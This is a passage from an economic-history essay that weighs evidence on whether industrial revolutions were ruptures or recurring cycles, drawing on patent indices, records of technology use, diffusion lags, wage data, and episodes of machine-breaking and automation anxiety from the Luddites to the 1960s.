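De Groot and Franses also compared their combined cycle with the economic long wave and found that the relationship reversed. Between 1750 and 1850 innovations were scarcest when the economy was at its low points, but from 1883 they were most plentiful then, as Mensch's theory requires. They also noted that the five cycle lengths are close to Fibonacci numbers (2, 3, 5, 8, 13...), and asked for more evidence before anyone tried to explain this.

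Long booms and slumps in the economy may not require clusters of inventions. Silverberg and Doris Lehnert simulated an economy in which innovations arrive at random at a constant average rate. Each innovation requires new machines, and firms invest most in the machines that earn the highest profits, so a new technology takes years to displace an old one. The simulated economy produced swings of 40 to 60 years, though not at regular intervals.

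### Reading the text of nine million patents

A newer method takes the choice of inventions away from experts. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, analysed the text of more than nine million American patents granted between 1840 and 2010. They looked for patents that differed from earlier ones and resembled later ones:

1. They gave a word or phrase more weight if a patent used it often and few earlier patents had used it. "Alternating current" therefore counts for a lot in Nikola Tesla's motor patent of 1888, even though tens of thousands of later patents contain the phrase.
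2. They compared pairs of patents by their weighted words and gave each pair a similarity score between 0 and 1.
3. For each patent they added up its similarity to patents filed in the five years before it and, separately, in the ten years after it.
4. They divided the later total by the earlier one:

importance = similarity to later patents / similarity to earlier patents

They then subtracted each year's average importance, to adjust for general changes in language, and classed the top tenth of all patents as breakthroughs. Their index is the number of breakthroughs granted each year divided by the US population.

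The index has three waves: 1870 to 1880, 1920 to 1935, and 1985 onwards. (The paper's abstract puts the first in the 1880s.) Telephones, electric lighting and railway improvements are prominent in the first wave, plastics and other chemicals in the second, and computing, genetics and telecommunications in the third.

To check their measure, Kelly and colleagues collected about 250 patents that online lists describe as historically important. On average, these ranked above 74% of all patents. They ranked above only 54% by citations from later patents, the more usual measure, but most of the gap between the two measures disappeared once both were adjusted for the year of the patent. Kelly and colleagues' measure also ranked some important patents far too low, placing pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

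The third wave is harder to interpret than the first two. Patents per head were roughly flat from 1870 to 1930, so a general rush to patent can't explain the first two waves. After 1980 patents per head rose steeply. Some of the third wave's breakthroughs may reflect that rise, particularly in software, where firms began to patent work they would once have left unpatented. A patent followed by many others of its kind looks influential even if the others would have appeared without it.

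The index is encouraging but limited evidence for Perez. It begins in 1840, too late to test her first two revolutions. Her remaining three correspond roughly to its three waves, but the timing within each surge varies. The first wave of patents began slightly before her starting date of 1875, while the second came twelve years after her date of 1908 and the third fourteen years after her date of 1971. The waves also began about a decade earlier than Kleinknecht's two strong periods, which a delay between patenting and first sale could explain. He had predicted another upsurge for the 1980s and 1990s, and the patents show one. However, three waves give only two intervals, of 50 and 65 years, which isn't much evidence for a cycle.

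### Gordon's one great century

The American economist Robert Gordon accepts that there have been several industrial revolutions but denies that they were comparable. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the inventions of the century after 1870 changed life more than any before or since, and that many of these changes could happen only once. Running water ended the daily work of carrying water into the house. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet, and has hardly become faster since. Central heating and air conditioning made indoor temperatures comfortable all year, leaving little to improve.

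Gordon's other main evidence is that American total factor productivity grew about a third as fast after 1970 as it had between 1920 and 1970. In his view, computers and the internet transformed entertainment, communication and information, but changed food, clothing, housing and transport much less. Gordon sees a rupture, though he places it in the United States and a century later than Toynbee did.

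The patent index shows a wave of breakthroughs after 1985, but this need not contradict Gordon, because Kelly and colleagues measured how much a patent influenced later patents, not how much it changed people's lives. A method of displaying graphics on a screen and a method of purifying a city's water each count as one breakthrough if both are new and widely copied. Equal numbers of breakthroughs could therefore have very unequal effects, as Gordon claims.

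The dip between the first two waves doesn't weaken his argument much either. He separates the inventions of the late nineteenth century from their benefits, which, according to Perez and Murray Leach, he dates mainly to 1900–1929, with further gains in smaller towns and the countryside until 1970. Such a delay is plausible, since Silverberg reports that he and Lehnert found that innovation predicted productivity growth well, but only 20 to 30 years later.

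If the same delay applied to the patents of the late 1980s, rapid productivity growth should have begun between 2005 and 2015. Gordon instead identifies a slowdown from 2004 to 2012, after a short burst of growth around the turn of the century. This favours his view that the revolutions were unequal, at least up to 2012. His argument about water pipes and jet aircraft is weaker as a forecast. People can't repeat those particular gains, but people in 1870 couldn't have repeated the gains from the first cotton mills either, and later inventions brought different gains.

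## Records of what people used, and for how long

Patents and lists of inventions date a technology from when it was new. Most users start using it decades later, and may keep using it long after inventors have moved on. In *The Shock of the Old*, the British historian David Edgerton (2008) argues that histories arranged by date of invention put technologies in the wrong period. Steam power was more important in 1900, both in total and relative to other sources of power, than in the decades around 1800, the period historians associate it with. Britain burned much more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s.

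Old and new machines also work side by side. In March 2004 newspapers reported a ten-second flight by NASA's X-43A, an unmanned space plane, as the latest step in a century of steady progress. A B-52 bomber from the 1950s carried it up. The same bomber had launched the X-15 rocket planes of the 1960s, whose pilots flew almost as fast as the X-43A.

### Horses, iron roofs and bicycles

The German army of the Second World War moved mostly by horse, though it is famous for its tanks. According to Edgerton's article *Creole technologies and global histories*, the army had 590,000 horses in 1939, assembled 625,000 for the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, and had 1.2 million at the beginning of 1945. An infantry division needed about 5,000 horses to move.

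American farms had 11 million horses in 1880 and more than 21 million at the peak in 1915, so these animals were not left over from an earlier age. Railways increased the demand for horses in towns because goods had to get to and from the station. In 1924 the largest British railway company owned 10,000 horses and just over a thousand motor vehicles.

Germany was short of lorries and fuel, so the German numbers don't show that horses were the best way to move an army. The British and American armies that landed in Normandy used hardly any horses, so the age of the horse had ended for them while the German army still depended on horses.

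Corrugated iron is another of Edgerton's cases. An English engineer patented it in 1829, and in the nineteenth century it spread with the British army and with settlers in Australia and the Americas. It became far more common in the twentieth century, in the fast-growing cities and villages of poor countries. In Rwanda the Belgian colonisers first used it on public buildings, and by the 1990s even the poorest houses had iron roofs. During the genocide of 1994 looters took the roofs of Tutsi homes, and Hutu refugees later carried sheets of iron to the Congo on their backs. Edgerton relies here more on eyewitness reports and aerial photographs than on production totals, so his evidence is less exact than it is for horses. He has better figures for a similar material, asbestos cement, which was patented in 1901 and still covered 24% of new subsidised houses in South Africa in the 1990s.

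World factories made about 10 million bicycles and 10 million cars in 1950, and the two stayed about equal until 1970. By the early 2000s they were making around 100 million bicycles and 40 million cars a year, mainly because Chinese bicycle production had grown from a few million to between 40 and 50 million. The BBC's *Why the bicycle's future looks bright* gives a later estimate of 120 million bicycles a year. The cycle-rickshaw was developed in the 1880s, but hardly anyone used it before 1929. By the late 1980s there were about 4 million. It needed the smooth roads that governments had built for cars and buses, so in many Asian cities this apparently older vehicle arrived after them.

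Counting bicycles and cars as equal units favors the bicycle, since a car costs far more and usually carries more people further. Edgerton accepts that a common thing need not be important. Paper clips, for example, are everywhere, but anyone without one can use a staple or a pin.

### The next best alternative

Edgerton's test of importance comes from economic history. It compares what people gained from a technology with what they would have gained from the best alternative. For transport, economists calculate a "social saving":

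social saving = (cost per ton by the next best means − cost per ton by rail) × tons carried by rail

Suppose railways carried a million tons at £1 a ton and canals would have charged £1.50. The social saving is £500,000. This is an upper limit, because at the higher price people would have sent fewer goods.

Robert Fogel used this method for American railways and found that they added less than 5% to national output in 1890. The economy was growing so fast that without railways it would have reached the same output in 1891 or 1892. Crafts reports Gary Hawke's estimate that railways in England and Wales contributed £9.7 million in 1850, a little under 2% of British output. Edgerton suspects that rockets and nuclear power contributed even less, and may have left the world poorer once all their costs are counted. He also thinks that people who imagine a world without computers usually picture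 every computer breaking down overnight, when they should picture a world that had kept improving punched cards, slide rules and teams of human calculators.

The test is useful against inflated claims for a single invention, but it removes only one invention at a time. Canals were a good substitute for railways in 1850 because Britain had spent decades building them. If canals and steamships had also been missing, the loss would have been much greater than the sum of the separate savings, since each was among the best alternatives to the others. The small figures for railways therefore count against naming an age after them, but don't show that industrialisation as a whole made little difference.

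### Wood, coal and oil together

The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, in *More and More and More*, extends Edgerton's argument to fuels. He argues that people added coal and then oil to wood and went on burning all three, whereas histories of energy usually describe a separate age for each. People now burn about 2 billion cubic metres of wood a year, three times as much as a century ago. Of all the coal ever mined, 95% was mined after 1900. Steam did not displace water power in the British textile industry either, where the use of water stayed stable through the nineteenth century. In France in 1860, half the companies with a steam engine also had another engine, usually water-powered.

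Fressoz also argues that the fuels depend on one another. Cars run on oil, but making them takes steel, and making steel takes coal. Coal mines needed wooden props to hold up their tunnels. In the CNRS News interview *The myth of energy transition* (2025), he said that British mines used between 3 and 4.5 million cubic metres of props a year in the early twentieth century. A century earlier, the British had burned 3.6 million cubic metres of firewood. Timber for props needs about four times as much land as firewood, so he estimates that Britain's energy required six or seven times as much forest in 1900 as in the mid-eighteenth century.

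Wrigley's figures for England and Wales, in which coal supplied 92% of energy by 1850, don't necessarily contradict this, because Wrigley measured shares of energy and Fressoz measures amounts. Wood's share can collapse while the amount used holds steady or grows, if total energy use grows fast enough. Fressoz thinks amounts matter more because forests and the climate respond to them, and he is right when those effects are the subject.

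Shares are more useful for dating a change in how the economy worked. British mines raised more than 200 million tonnes of coal a year around 1900, or at least 45 tonnes for each cubic metre of props they used. Burning that coal gave well over a hundred times as much heat as burning the props would have. Britain still needed forests to mine coal, but it no longer had to grow its energy. Measured per person, firewood use has also fallen, because world population has roughly quadrupled in a century.

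Fressoz acknowledges some exceptions. Whale oil disappeared as a source of energy, diesel engines replaced steam engines in the 1920s and 1930s, and people now use a third less sheep's wool than in the 1950s. Particular machines can also go out of use while the materials they depended on remain in use. Electric light made paraffin lamps obsolete, but by the 2000s car headlights alone used more oil than all the world's lamps had in 1900.

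Age of Transformation's *The Delusion of “No Energy Transition”* objects that world totals hide real displacement in particular countries. Britain, which closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, is an obvious example. Fressoz answers that Britain officially burns about 9 million tonnes of coal a year, but uses about 50 million counting the coal that went into its imports. Even 50 million is far below what Britain burned in the 1950s, so the objection is partly right. Fressoz says only that earlier changes of fuel are no precedent for a move away from fossil fuels, not that such a move is impossible.

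### Why steam and electricity paid off late

Some technologies matter mainly through what other people do with them. In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology by three features:

- many industries use it
- it keeps improving for a long time
- it makes invention in the industries that use it more productive, and their inventions in turn make it worth improving further.

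The last feature explains why the benefits can arrive slowly. Firms have to buy the machine and also invent uses for it.

Edgerton doubts that economists can say where one such technology ends. They list the steam engine, but could as easily list the heat engine, which would include petrol engines, diesel engines and turbines. If electricity includes radio and television, it is hard to separate from information technology. This makes it difficult to count revolutions, because a broader label combines two of them into one.

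Crafts estimated how much steam contributed to the growth of British output per worker. Part of the contribution is the growth in the stock of engines multiplied by their share of national income. Between 1800 and 1830 the stock grew by 3.9% a year, but engines earned only about 0.2% of national income, so they added 0.008 percentage points a year. The other part is productivity growth in supplying steam power, which was about zero in those years. Crafts set the results beside similar estimates for later technologies:

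| Technology | Country and period | Points added to annual growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | Britain, 1760–1830 | less than 0.01 |
| Steam, including railways | Britain, 1830–1860 | 0.24 |
| Electricity | United States, 1899–1929 | 0.54 |
| Computers and communications | United States, 1974–1990 | 0.61 |

Railways account for 0.20 of the 0.24 points after 1830. Steam had a small effect before then because few people used it. The country had about 160,000 steam horsepower in 1830, compared with 9.65 million in 1907. Water power was cheaper for most textile manufacturers until the 1830s.

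The comparison somewhat favors electricity. Its figure includes 0.24 points for improvements in factories that adopted it, and the figures for steam include nothing similar. They also leave out the coal that miners could reach only because engines pumped the pits dry. But even if the true figure for steam from 1760 to 1830 were ten times the estimate, it would still be under a tenth of a point a year.

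Crafts still considers it reasonable to call the Industrial Revolution a "historical discontinuity" and to credit new technology for it. Output per worker grew almost half a percentage point a year faster after 1780 than before, and cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways together contributed about that much between 1780 and 1860. On his evidence, dating the break from James Watt's improved engine of 1769 is at least sixty years too early for steam but may be about right for cotton.

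Electricity is the best-known case of delay. The economic historian Paul David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, used it to explain why computers had not yet made the American economy noticeably more productive. He drew on Warren Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, who traced the change in American factories between 1880 and 1930. It went roughly like this:

1. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine, and placed them according to the power they needed, not the order of the work.
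2. Some owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Productivity barely improved.
3. Others gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, which wasted less power.
4. Engineers finally put a separate motor on every machine. Factories no longer needed shafts, so owners could build on a single floor and arrange the machines in the order in which the product moved. A worker could also stop one machine without stopping the rest.

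The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to David's argument, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to pass half. The effect on productivity came in the early 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations. David's main explanation, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, is that the old factories still worked, so it was unprofitable to tear them down just to save on drive belts.

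This account explains factories convincingly, but computers less so. By Crafts's figures, computers and communications were already adding more to American growth in 1974–1990 than electricity had added in its best-known decades. The slow growth of those years must have come largely from the rest of the economy. Crafts also points out that electricity raised growth quickly compared with steam, and computers more quickly still.

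### How long technologies took to reach other countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), the economists Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them, on average, 47 years after their invention. The version they published in 2010 gives an average of 45 years.

Comin and Hobijn rarely had a record of a technology's first user in a country, so they inferred the date of first use from the shape of the curve showing use over time. Use grows fast at first and then more slowly, so a country where it is still rising steeply when it has levelled off elsewhere probably started later. They took the American curve as their standard. For steam and motor merchant ships, this gave starting dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

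These dates mark when a country appears to have started using a technology, judging by its overall pattern of use. They don't record actual events, such as Mitsubishi's start as a Japanese steamship company in 1870. Comin and Hobijn discarded 394 of their 1,278 estimates because those implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented.

They found that adoption lags have shortened steadily. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the average lag was 4.3 years shorter, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. This favours gradualism, at least about the speed of diffusion, since neither computers nor post-war trade seems to have started the acceleration.

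In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The last column below gives the longest lag among the fastest tenth of countries.

| Technology | Date of invention | Average lag in years | Fastest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 | 35 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 17 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 1 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 |
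| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 36 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 |

The averages exaggerate how much adoption lags have shortened. The data include countries that took a century to build railways, but they cannot yet include a country that first takes up the internet fifty years after its invention, in 2033. This problem affects the fastest countries less, and their lags show no steady decline. They took up the telephone sooner after its invention than they did the personal computer. Still, mobile phones reached almost every country within a few decades, which railways never did, so the slower countries have been catching up sooner.

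Two of the definitions also affect the results. Fink and colleagues measure 4G by the number of people who live within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone. They date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although Edgerton notes that about a fifth of Berlin's motor taxis were electric between 1907 and 1918. Counting from 1907 would make the lag about a century.

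Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries, once they have a technology, use it about 53% as intensively as rich countries do, and among inventions from before 1990 the gap was wider for newer ones. Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, conclude that the late arrival of technologies explains much of the growing income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, while differences in how intensively countries used them explain the gap that opened in the twentieth.

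### What a record of use can date

Good records of use can show when a technology became common in a particular place, when its use peaked and when something else replaced it. But as with the power-loom, they can't show which point in that history should count as a boundary between periods.

Slow diffusion also doesn't rule out a rupture. Farming took nearly three thousand years to spread from Greece to Britain, and few archaeologists doubt that it changed human life profoundly. Coal took about three centuries to supply nearly all of England's energy, and no earlier society had made such a change. If a rupture means a lasting difference between before and after, it can take a century or more. Data on use count only against the stronger claim that people living around 1800 crossed into a new age within a generation. Edgerton doesn't claim more than this. In the strategy+business interview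 *Technology and Its Discontents*, he denied arguing that new things don't matter. He said that he wanted to emphasise and even celebrate rapid change, and that his complaint was about "pseudo-change".

Some technologies matter even though people rarely use them. Edgerton calls some of these reserve technologies, such as the lifeboats on a ship or the candles in a house with electric light. Most are older, simpler devices that people turn to when the usual one fails. A nuclear weapon is a different sort of reserve, because it may change what other governments do while it stays in storage. Atomic bombs were used in war only in August 1945, so a count of wartime use would place them entirely in that month. American B-29s devastated Korea with ordinary bombs a few years later, and Edgerton regrets that people pay more attention to the atomic bombs that were not used there than to this destruction.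 He has a point about the destruction, but historians cannot tell from the number of bombs dropped or stored whether fear of them altered anyone's decisions. For that, they need records of what leaders discussed and what they decided not to do.

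## Protest against machines and what followed

Most people encounter the recurrence reading as a story about jobs. A new machine threatens some workers, they protest and perhaps smash it, the protest fails, and a generation later there is more work at better pay. Testing this story requires asking what the protesters objected to, whether the machines caused the protest, and whether the people who lost work were the same people who later gained.

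### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites were skilled textile workers in the Midlands and North of England who broke machines in the name of an imaginary commander, Ned Ludd. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, dates the first attack under that name to 11 March 1811, in the Nottinghamshire village of Arnold. The worst years were 1811 to 1813, with further outbreaks in 1814 and 1816. Workers in different regions had different complaints:

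- Framework knitters in the Midlands made stockings on hand-powered frames. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap cloth for cutting and sewing into stockings, and who hired people without the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required.
- Cotton weavers around Manchester attacked factories that used steam-powered looms, often in the course of food riots.
- Croppers in the West Riding of Yorkshire trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. The new shearing frames did the job with much less skill, though not as well.

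The weavers and croppers fit the popular picture of craftsmen facing a machine that did their work, but the knitters don't. The knitting frame was more than two hundred years old, and the knitters objected to how some owners used it. In a declaration of 1 January 1812, available as the Marxists Internet Archive's *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*, they promised to break frames that made "spurious articles" and frames whose owners paid less than the rates agreed in 1809 and 1810 or did not pay wages in coin.

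The Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters and weavers worked in scattered cottages and had no strike funds, and an act of 1799 had banned trade unions, as Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* explains. A strike could easily collapse if neighbours kept working, and breaking their frames prevented that. Northumberland miners had burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable wage rise, though they had nothing against the machinery.

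Hobsbawm's best example is the silk weavers of Spitalfields in London. They rioted against labour-saving machines in 1675, against people who wore printed calico in 1719 and against low-paid immigrants in 1736, and in the 1760s they wrecked looms in disputes over pay. He thought their aim each time was to protect their work and standard of living. He accepted that workers sometimes hated a new machine, but they were selective. Rioters in Lancashire in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with up to 24 spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories.

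Hobsbawm wrote to defend the early labour movement, and he may well have chosen riots that worked. Still, his point about targets doesn't depend on how often the rioters won. Many of the entries in a list of machine-breaking in Britain from 1675 to 1830 were wage disputes, even though the list looks like a long series of reactions to new technology.

The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. Binfield argues that machinery cannot have been the main cause of Luddism, because the attacks ended once the government lifted its wartime restrictions on trade, food became cheaper and some employers made concessions on wages. But the government also used soldiers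 and spies, so the timing doesn't show which of these factors mattered most.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began to riot and destroy threshing machines. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. The labourers invented a leader called Captain Swing. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive.

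Historians had also blamed the riots on a poor harvest, the enclosure of common land and news of revolution in France. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the effect of threshing machines. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, such as notices of farms for sale, and added machines listed in agricultural surveys. They compared these records with reports of riots in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

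This gap could be misleading. Farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect, or something else may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for a cause of machine use that should have had no other connection with unrest, and chose the soil:

1. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat.
2. British farmers sowed wheat more often on light soils, because heavy clay was hard to work.
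3. Parishes with entirely heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines as parishes with none.
4. Before 1830, the type of soil made no clear difference to the amount of unrest.
5. If parishes with light soil rioted more in 1830–32, the machines are the likely reason.

Riots were more than twice as common on the lightest soils as on the heaviest. The estimated size of the machines' effect calls for more caution because it depends heavily on the method. In the simple comparison, which holds other parish characteristics constant, each recorded machine is associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 extra incidents. The soil method gives 6.4 to 6.6, which is very large given that the average parish had only 0.3 incidents.

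The gap probably comes largely from machines missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. If the advertisements missed the same share of machines elsewhere, there were roughly nine machines for every one recorded, and 6.5 incidents per recorded machine become about 0.7 per actual machine, which is still a large effect. The main remaining doubt is whether soil affected unrest in some other way. For instance, a bad wheat harvest would have hurt wheat-growing parishes most, whether or not they had machines.

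The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could leave for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed most of the common land. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, but it makes sense that people's response to the same machine depended on what else they could live on.

The courts passed 252 death sentences, but only 19 were carried out. Yet the rioters partly succeeded. Hobsbawm reports that threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. He admitted that he couldn't tell how much of this was due to the labourers, because many farmers disliked the machines too, and some had left theirs in the open for the crowd to break. In an earlier version of their paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth found that the adoption of new technology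 and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas.

### Engels' Pause

Engels wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named a period after him. By Allen's figures, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. His annual growth rates show the worst of the pause between 1800 and 1830:

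| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen's explanation is that the gains went to owners of capital until there was enough capital to go round:

1. After 1800 new techniques spread, and the economy needed more machinery, housing and city streets to make use of them.
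2. Employers could rarely use extra workers in place of capital, so capital was scarce and its owners could charge more for it. The profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth.
3. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits. Higher profits therefore paid for more investment.
4. By the middle of the century the stock of capital had caught up, and from then on wages grew along with output.

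Allen's mathematical model of this process reproduces the timing of the pause well. He set the model to match the shares of income that went to labour, capital and land in 1770 and 1860, so its fit in those two years is not evidence that it is right. But it also follows the path between those dates and, with larger errors, the broad trends from 1860 to the First World War.

Bouscasse and colleagues instead blame population growth for holding down wages. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. In their Malthusian model, such growth can hold wages down even while productivity rises and without capitalists taking a larger share.

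Allen's own work partly supports this view. When he ran his model without population growth, the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to house and equip so many new workers. But he pointed out that wages rose after 1860 even though the population grew just as fast, so in his account population growth was necessary for the pause but not enough to cause it.

The two explanations also partly concern different decades. Bouscasse and colleagues used the wages of building workers, which stagnated during the eighteenth century and rose sharply after 1800, whereas in Allen's figures wages stopped rising in 1800. Estimates of real wage growth between 1780 and 1840 range from Allen's 12% to Gregory Clark's 46.5%, and if Clark's estimate is right, there was no pause in wage growth to explain.

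Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, prefers the lower wage figures but doubts that capital gained at labour's expense. He first corrected Allen's 46% rise in output per worker to 39%. His main argument is about prices. Labour's share of national income is

labour's share = (wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

Allen had divided wages by the price of what workers bought, which is the right way to measure their standard of living. Measuring their share of income requires dividing by the price of what the economy produced. British factories made goods, such as cotton cloth, that were rapidly getting cheaper, so a wage that bought little more bread could still equal the value of much more cloth. Measured this way, labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. The share of profits did rise, from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860,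 but most of that gain came from the landlords' share.

Living standards probably lagged behind output in the early nineteenth century, though the size of the lag depends on whose wages one uses. Crafts adds that population growth like that of 1770 to 1820 would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier times, but real wages rose by 12% over those years.

Whether the pause is a useful precedent depends on what caused it. If Allen is right, a burst of new technology could hold wages down again wherever capital is scarce. If population growth was mainly responsible, another pause is much less likely in a country with a stable population.

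### Who waited, and how long

In Allen's account, wages took about forty years to catch up, which was most of a working life. Someone who started work in 1800 might well have died before then. In some trades, wages took longer to catch up or never did.

Before the factories, spinning thread by hand was probably the largest employment in Britain outside farming. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that it employed about 700,000 people in 1770, or 8% of the population, nearly all of them women and children. By the 1830s machines had completely replaced hand spinning. In 1851 less than 1% of the population worked in the textile factory jobs that directly replaced it, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

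Nobody collected unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider used more than 200 written descriptions of local work. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young found work for women widely available. Of the 1,563 parishes that answered a royal commission on poor relief in 1834, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. Schneider found that, of the places that appear in both sources, only one had been short of women's work in Young's time, but half were by the 1830s.

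These sources can't show how many women lost their living to machines. Farming was also depressed after the Napoleonic Wars, and the population was growing fast. But some parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked. Schneider thinks the episode is probably one reason women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

Allen, in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, describes how factory spinning in the 1780s produced so much cheap yarn that demand for hand-loom weavers soared and their earnings rose. Then power-looms spread, the price of cloth fell, and the weavers' "golden age" ended in poverty and unemployment. An observer in 1790 could have correctly cited the weavers as proof that machines create work, because the job losses came later.

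The amount of protest is also a poor guide to the amount of harm. The loss of hand-spinning was the largest case of job losses, but it never produced anything as famous as Luddism, although workers and their families did destroy some spinning machines in the 1770s. The croppers, a small trade, fought much harder. Hobsbawm explains that they were well organised and controlled who could work in the trade. Most spinners were women who worked at home and fitted spinning around other jobs, which must have made organising difficult.

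### The automation scare of the 1960s

In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The group argued that such systems could produce almost without limit while needing less and less labour. They wrote that the new era differed from the industrial one as much as the industrial era had differed from the agricultural. Since jobs could no longer distribute income, they argued, the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

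Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress the same year. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr. In their 1966 report, they looked for evidence of the new era in productivity figures. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2% a year in the decades before 1945 and by about 3.2% since 1947. Much of the increase came from farming, and the commission saw no sign of a break sharp enough to make labour unnecessary. It blamed unemployment mainly on weak demand. In its view, technology "eliminates jobs, not work", because it displaces particular people in particular places without reducing the total amount of work.

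American unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, and about 8.5 million more people had jobs, so the memorandum was wrong about the near future. The commission's diagnosis was more accurate, though employment rose partly because a 1964 tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War raised demand. The recovery also left some people out. In the mid-1960s about 97% of American men aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work, and by the 2010s fewer than 90% were. Economists disagree about how much of this decline technology caused.

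The 1960s were less like the Luddite years than the popular story suggests. American unions were legal, and some accepted new machinery in exchange for benefits. In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the Pacific coast agreed to let employers introduce machinery in return for guaranteed pay and early retirement. People who disagreed about the machines could still agree on how to help the workers they displaced. The commission rejected the memorandum's forecast but recommended a minimum income for families and a large programme of public jobs.

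### Collections of alarm and resistance

In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth surveyed two centuries of worries about technology. They found three recurring fears: that machines would put people out of work, that industrial work or having no work would degrade them, and that invention would cease. Their examples include the economist David Ricardo, who at first thought machinery good for all classes but in 1821 accepted that it could harm workers, and John Maynard Keynes, who in 1930 predicted a 15-hour working week within a century.

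The three economists concluded that lasting mass unemployment had never followed and was unlikely to in future, though they accepted that the adjustment had been long and painful for many. Mokyr, one of the three, had once ranked the Industrial Revolution with the development of language. His positions are consistent, because that ranking concerns how far technology changed human life, while the conclusion about unemployment concerns how people reacted and whether they found work.

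Their survey is good evidence that the worry recurs but weaker evidence about harm, because the people who worried in print were mostly economists and politicians, and many of those who lost most left no record. Schneider names Mokyr among those who doubt that technology has ever caused large-scale, long-term unemployment, and thinks the hand spinners prove him wrong.

In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation at Harvard, collected cases of resistance to innovations including coffee, the printing of the Koran, margarine, tractors, refrigeration and genetically modified crops. He argued that people oppose an innovation when they expect to lose income, status or a way of life, and when others seem likely to benefit, but seldom because it is new.

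His chapter on recorded music follows a dispute from start to finish. When American cinemas switched to sound films at the end of the 1920s, about 20,000 musicians who had accompanied silent films lost their jobs. Radio stations and bars then began to play records, which musicians themselves had made, instead of hiring bands. In August 1942 the musicians' union, led by James Petrillo, forbade its members to make records for commercial companies. The companies sold old recordings and hired singers, who did not belong to the union, to perform with choirs in place of bands. President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to end the ban, but Petrillo refused.

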